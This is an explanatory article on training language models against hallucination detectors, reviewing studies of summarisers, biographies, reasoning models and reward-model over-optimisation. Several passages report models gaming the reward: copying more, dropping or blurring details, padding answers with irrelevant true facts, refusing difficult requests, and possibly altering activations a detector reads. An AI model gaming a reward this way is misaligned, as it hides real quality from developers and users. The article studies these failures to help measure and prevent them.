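Human raters confirmed that training produced a large improvement, but the detector overestimated it. The share of unsupported summaries fell from 36% to 5% according to the detector, a reduction of 85%, and from 73% to 43% according to the raters, a reduction of 40%.

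Judging by these figures, the detector also seems to have become much worse at finding the summariser's errors. Before training, it flagged 36% of summaries while people judged 73% unsupported, so it could have caught at most half of the unsupported ones. After training with α = 0.1, it could have caught at most 12% of them. Both limits are approximate because the raters read summaries of only 100 articles, while the detector scored the whole test set.

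The team examined the errors that remained after this training. A majority of raters judged the summary unsupported for 39 of the 100 articles, and 28 of those summaries had small, local errors, mostly an added name, number, place or job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, a post he had held but the article didn't mention. The detector had passed most of these summaries. Roit and colleagues suggest that it may confuse facts from its own training data with the article's contents, and they acknowledge that training can't remove errors that the reward doesn't detect.

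The summariser also learned to include less detail. The researchers examined 60 cases in which the detector's verdict changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27, the summariser had dropped a detail such as a time or place, and in 13 it had made one vaguer, for example by changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth". Readers didn't seem to mind, since they rated the shorter summaries higher for covering the main points. A much smaller summariser, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries even more, to half the length of the journalists' own.

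### Training for factual biographies

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) trained language models to be more factual. Their reward came from FactScore, which uses GPT-3.5 to split an answer into claims and a small fine-tuned model to check each claim against a Wikipedia article. The score is the share of claims the article supports.

The team had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write several short biographies of each person and several answers to each medical question. In every pair of responses to the same prompt, they labelled the one with the higher FactScore as preferred. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other without scoring new outputs during training.

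FactScore was also the main measure of success, so the team hired people to check responses from Llama-1 against Wikipedia. The table shows the share of correct facts.

| | Before training | After training | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FactScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 76% |
| Biographies, human check | 58.2% | 84.6% | 63% |
| Medical answers, FactScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 58% |
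| Medical answers, human check | 66.2% | 83.8% | 52% |

FactScore exaggerated the improvement much less than the NLI detector did in the study of summaries. It scored biographies too high and medical answers too low, both before and after training.

By FactScore's count, training took Llama-1's biographies from an average of 13.8 correct and 12.2 incorrect facts to 14.8 correct and 3.8 incorrect, so the model didn't become more accurate simply by claiming less. Training also changed the writing. Some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order, and GPT-4 rated the trained model's text as less conversational for 77.5% of 40 prompts.

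Tian and colleagues also trained a version using a model's own confidence instead of FactScore. They measured confidence by asking the model about each claim 20 times and counting how often it gave its most common answer. FactScore could then serve as a mostly separate evaluator, although GPT-3.5 extracted the claims for both the confidence measure and FactScore. For Llama-2's biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 70.1% to 84.6%, compared with 89.5% for the version trained on FactScore. The five-point difference could mean that confidence is a weaker signal, or that the version trained on FactScore picked up some of FactScore's quirks.

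### Did the model improve, or copy more?

A summariser can become more faithful by copying more of the source, which may not be what the developer wanted. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured how much copying alone improves faithfulness. They divided news headlines into four groups by the share of each headline's words that appeared in the article. They then trained one summariser on each group, without trying to improve faithfulness, and had people judge the output on 200 articles.

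| Training group | Words from the article | Faithful, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |

Plotting these four points gives a curve of the faithfulness expected from a summariser at each level of copying. A method does better than copying only if it lies above the curve.

One method trained the summariser only on the words that the detector DAE had accepted as factual. The resulting headlines were 86.3% faithful, compared with 83.3% for the ordinary summariser. But 78.2% of their words came from the article, and the curve gives about 87.5% faithfulness at that level of copying, so more copying alone could have produced the whole improvement.

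Using a detector to choose among finished headlines worked better. Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned FactCC on their human labels, generated a headline with each of the four summarisers, and chose the one that copied least among those the detector passed. With one version of this selector, 68.4% of the headlines' words came from the article, and human judges rather than FactCC rated the headlines 86.0% faithful, about two points above the curve. The headlines also copied less than the ordinary summariser's.

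The same reasoning suggests that copying explains little of the improvement in the BBC summaries. With α = 0.1, the share of summary words taken from the article rose by six points. At the average slope of the headline curve, that would raise faithfulness by about three points, but the raters found a gain of 29. The estimate is rough because the two datasets differ, but that is unlikely to account for so large a gap.

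### The over-optimisation curve

Training for longer against the same detector may eventually stop helping because of over-optimisation, where the score keeps improving while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for reward models, networks trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer.

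Human judges would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its labels. They then optimised a generator against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose at first and later fell.

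They described the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the outputs have moved. With the original generator's score set at zero, the gold score is:

- Best of n: d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets the initial benefit of optimisation and β sets how quickly it wears off. Both depend on the proxy and the method, and this α is unrelated to the α in the entailment reward. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score peaks when d = α/(2β).

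The next table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Responses generated | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten responses. After the peak, extra responses make the result worse even though the proxy score keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed it with an experiment using up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the original generator, like the one in the entailment reward, didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that generator. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn this result may depend on their settings.

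DPO is also prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) fitted a new formula using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They also warn that performance can level off or decline.

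The shape of the curve is a reasonable warning for anyone training against a detector, but a developer can't use these formulas to decide when to stop. All three studies use a model as the gold standard, and that model may share errors with its proxies that people would notice. The proxies also predict general preferences, while a detector checks whether claims have support, so it may fail in quite different ways. Fitting α and β for a detector would require human labels at several points during training.

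The summarisation study shows no sign of a decline. The version that moved further from the original did better with both human raters and the detector, which suggests it hadn't passed the peak. But two versions are too few to show where the peak is.

### Rewards for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, made a larger share of unsupported claims than comparable models without this training. The team, most of whom work at Meta, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason about facts, using this reward:

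F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that a tool called VeriScore finds support for through Google searches. W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision (the share of claims with support), detail and relevance. λ and μ weight the last two.

The table shows the results for different combinations, averaged over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer over the original model's.

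| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the highest precision, but GPT-4o rated the resulting answers the worst. The model had learned to add correct statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A detector that checks only whether claims are supported can't penalise irrelevant facts like these.

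The team used different models for training and evaluation. During training, Llama-3.3-70B extracted and checked the claims, and a small Llama model judged relevance. For the final results, the team used the original VeriScore, with its own fine-tuned models, and GPT-4o. This gives some protection against learning to exploit errors specific to one judge, but both versions of VeriScore split answers into claims and search Google, so they may share errors. The researchers skipped human validation because of its cost, and they acknowledge that the model may have adapted to what VeriScore rewards.

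Some recent work also combines a factuality reward with other rewards or penalties. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes rewarding a model for a correct final answer and for each reasoning sentence that an LLM judges to be entailed by the evidence. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds rewards for readability and format, and a penalty for length. A length penalty discourages padding, but it could also encourage the loss of detail seen in the BBC summaries.

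Using a detector that reads internal activations as a reward would carry a further risk. If it reads the activations of the generator being trained, the generator could raise its score by changing those activations without making its text more accurate. The classifier that Rathmayr and colleagues built reads the activations of a separate language model, which a developer could leave unchanged during training. This would prevent the generator from changing the activations directly, though it could still learn to write text that misleads the classifier.

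### Optimising without training

A developer can optimise against a detector without using it as a reward, by choosing the version of a model with the lowest measured hallucination rate. Suppose a team saves 20 versions, or checkpoints, during training, and all of them have a true hallucination rate of 5%. The example detector should measure each at 13.5%. If the team tests each checkpoint on its own sample of 1,000 texts, the lowest measured rate will be about 11.5% on average, by luck alone. The Rogan–Gladen correction would turn that into about 2%.

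Testing on fresh texts reveals this kind of luck, because the chosen checkpoint's measured rate will return to about 13.5%. Fresh texts don't help if the detector wrongly flags one checkpoint's style less often than another's. If specificity is 92% on one checkpoint's texts and 88% on another's, the measured rates are 11.6% and 15.4%, and the gap will remain however many new texts are tested.

The same applies to choosing a prompt or a product by its leaderboard rank. Telling a generator to quote its source closely will probably improve its score from any detector that favours copying. Vectara keeps its leaderboard's articles private, but anyone can download HHEM-2.1-Open and adjust a prompt until the score improves. If the closed version makes similar errors, part of that gain will carry over to the leaderboard.

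### Checking a system after optimisation

The usual advice is to evaluate with a different detector from the one used for training or filtering. This works well if the two make unrelated errors. In the filtering example, a second detector with the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 16.1% of the published texts, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would convert that to the true rate, 8.7%.

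Now suppose the second detector catches only 20% of the hallucinations that the first one missed. It can still have 80% sensitivity on unfiltered drafts if it catches 95% of the ones the first caught. It would flag 10.9% of the published texts, and the correction would give 1.2%. A published accuracy figure for the second detector wouldn't reveal the problem.

Shared errors on this scale are plausible, since one LLM judge on TRIVIA+ repeated about 88% of the errors made by the model that had labelled the data. Before relying on a second detector, a developer should therefore test it on human-labelled hallucinations that the first one missed.

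Human labels on the optimised system's outputs are the strongest check. The annotators need a random sample that includes texts the detector passed, and they shouldn't see the detector's results. Labels from before training aren't enough, because the system now makes different errors.

A developer also needs to measure whether the system got worse in other ways as its score improved. Copying, length and the number of correct facts each changed in at least one of the studies above. Refusals matter too, because a generator that declines difficult requests has fewer chances to hallucinate. Ant Group trained its model partly on examples of refusing to answer, but the table that reports the 0.6% rate doesn't show how often the model answered.

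Detector rewards are worth using when these checks confirm the gain. In the BBC summaries, reinforcement learning worked far better than filtering the training data with the same detector, and people also preferred the results on other measures. In the biographies, it removed most of the factual errors without reducing the number of correct facts. Neither project needed human labels for its training examples beyond those used to build the detector.

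Confirming a large gain takes relatively few human ratings. Roit and colleagues used 100 articles with three raters each and measured a rise from 27.3% before training to 56.6% after, with a margin of five to six points on each rate. Confirming a very low hallucination rate takes more work. Even if readers found no hallucinations in 500 random outputs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. Checking those 500 outputs would cost about $2,000 at the roughly $4 per long answer that Chen and colleagues cite for human checking.
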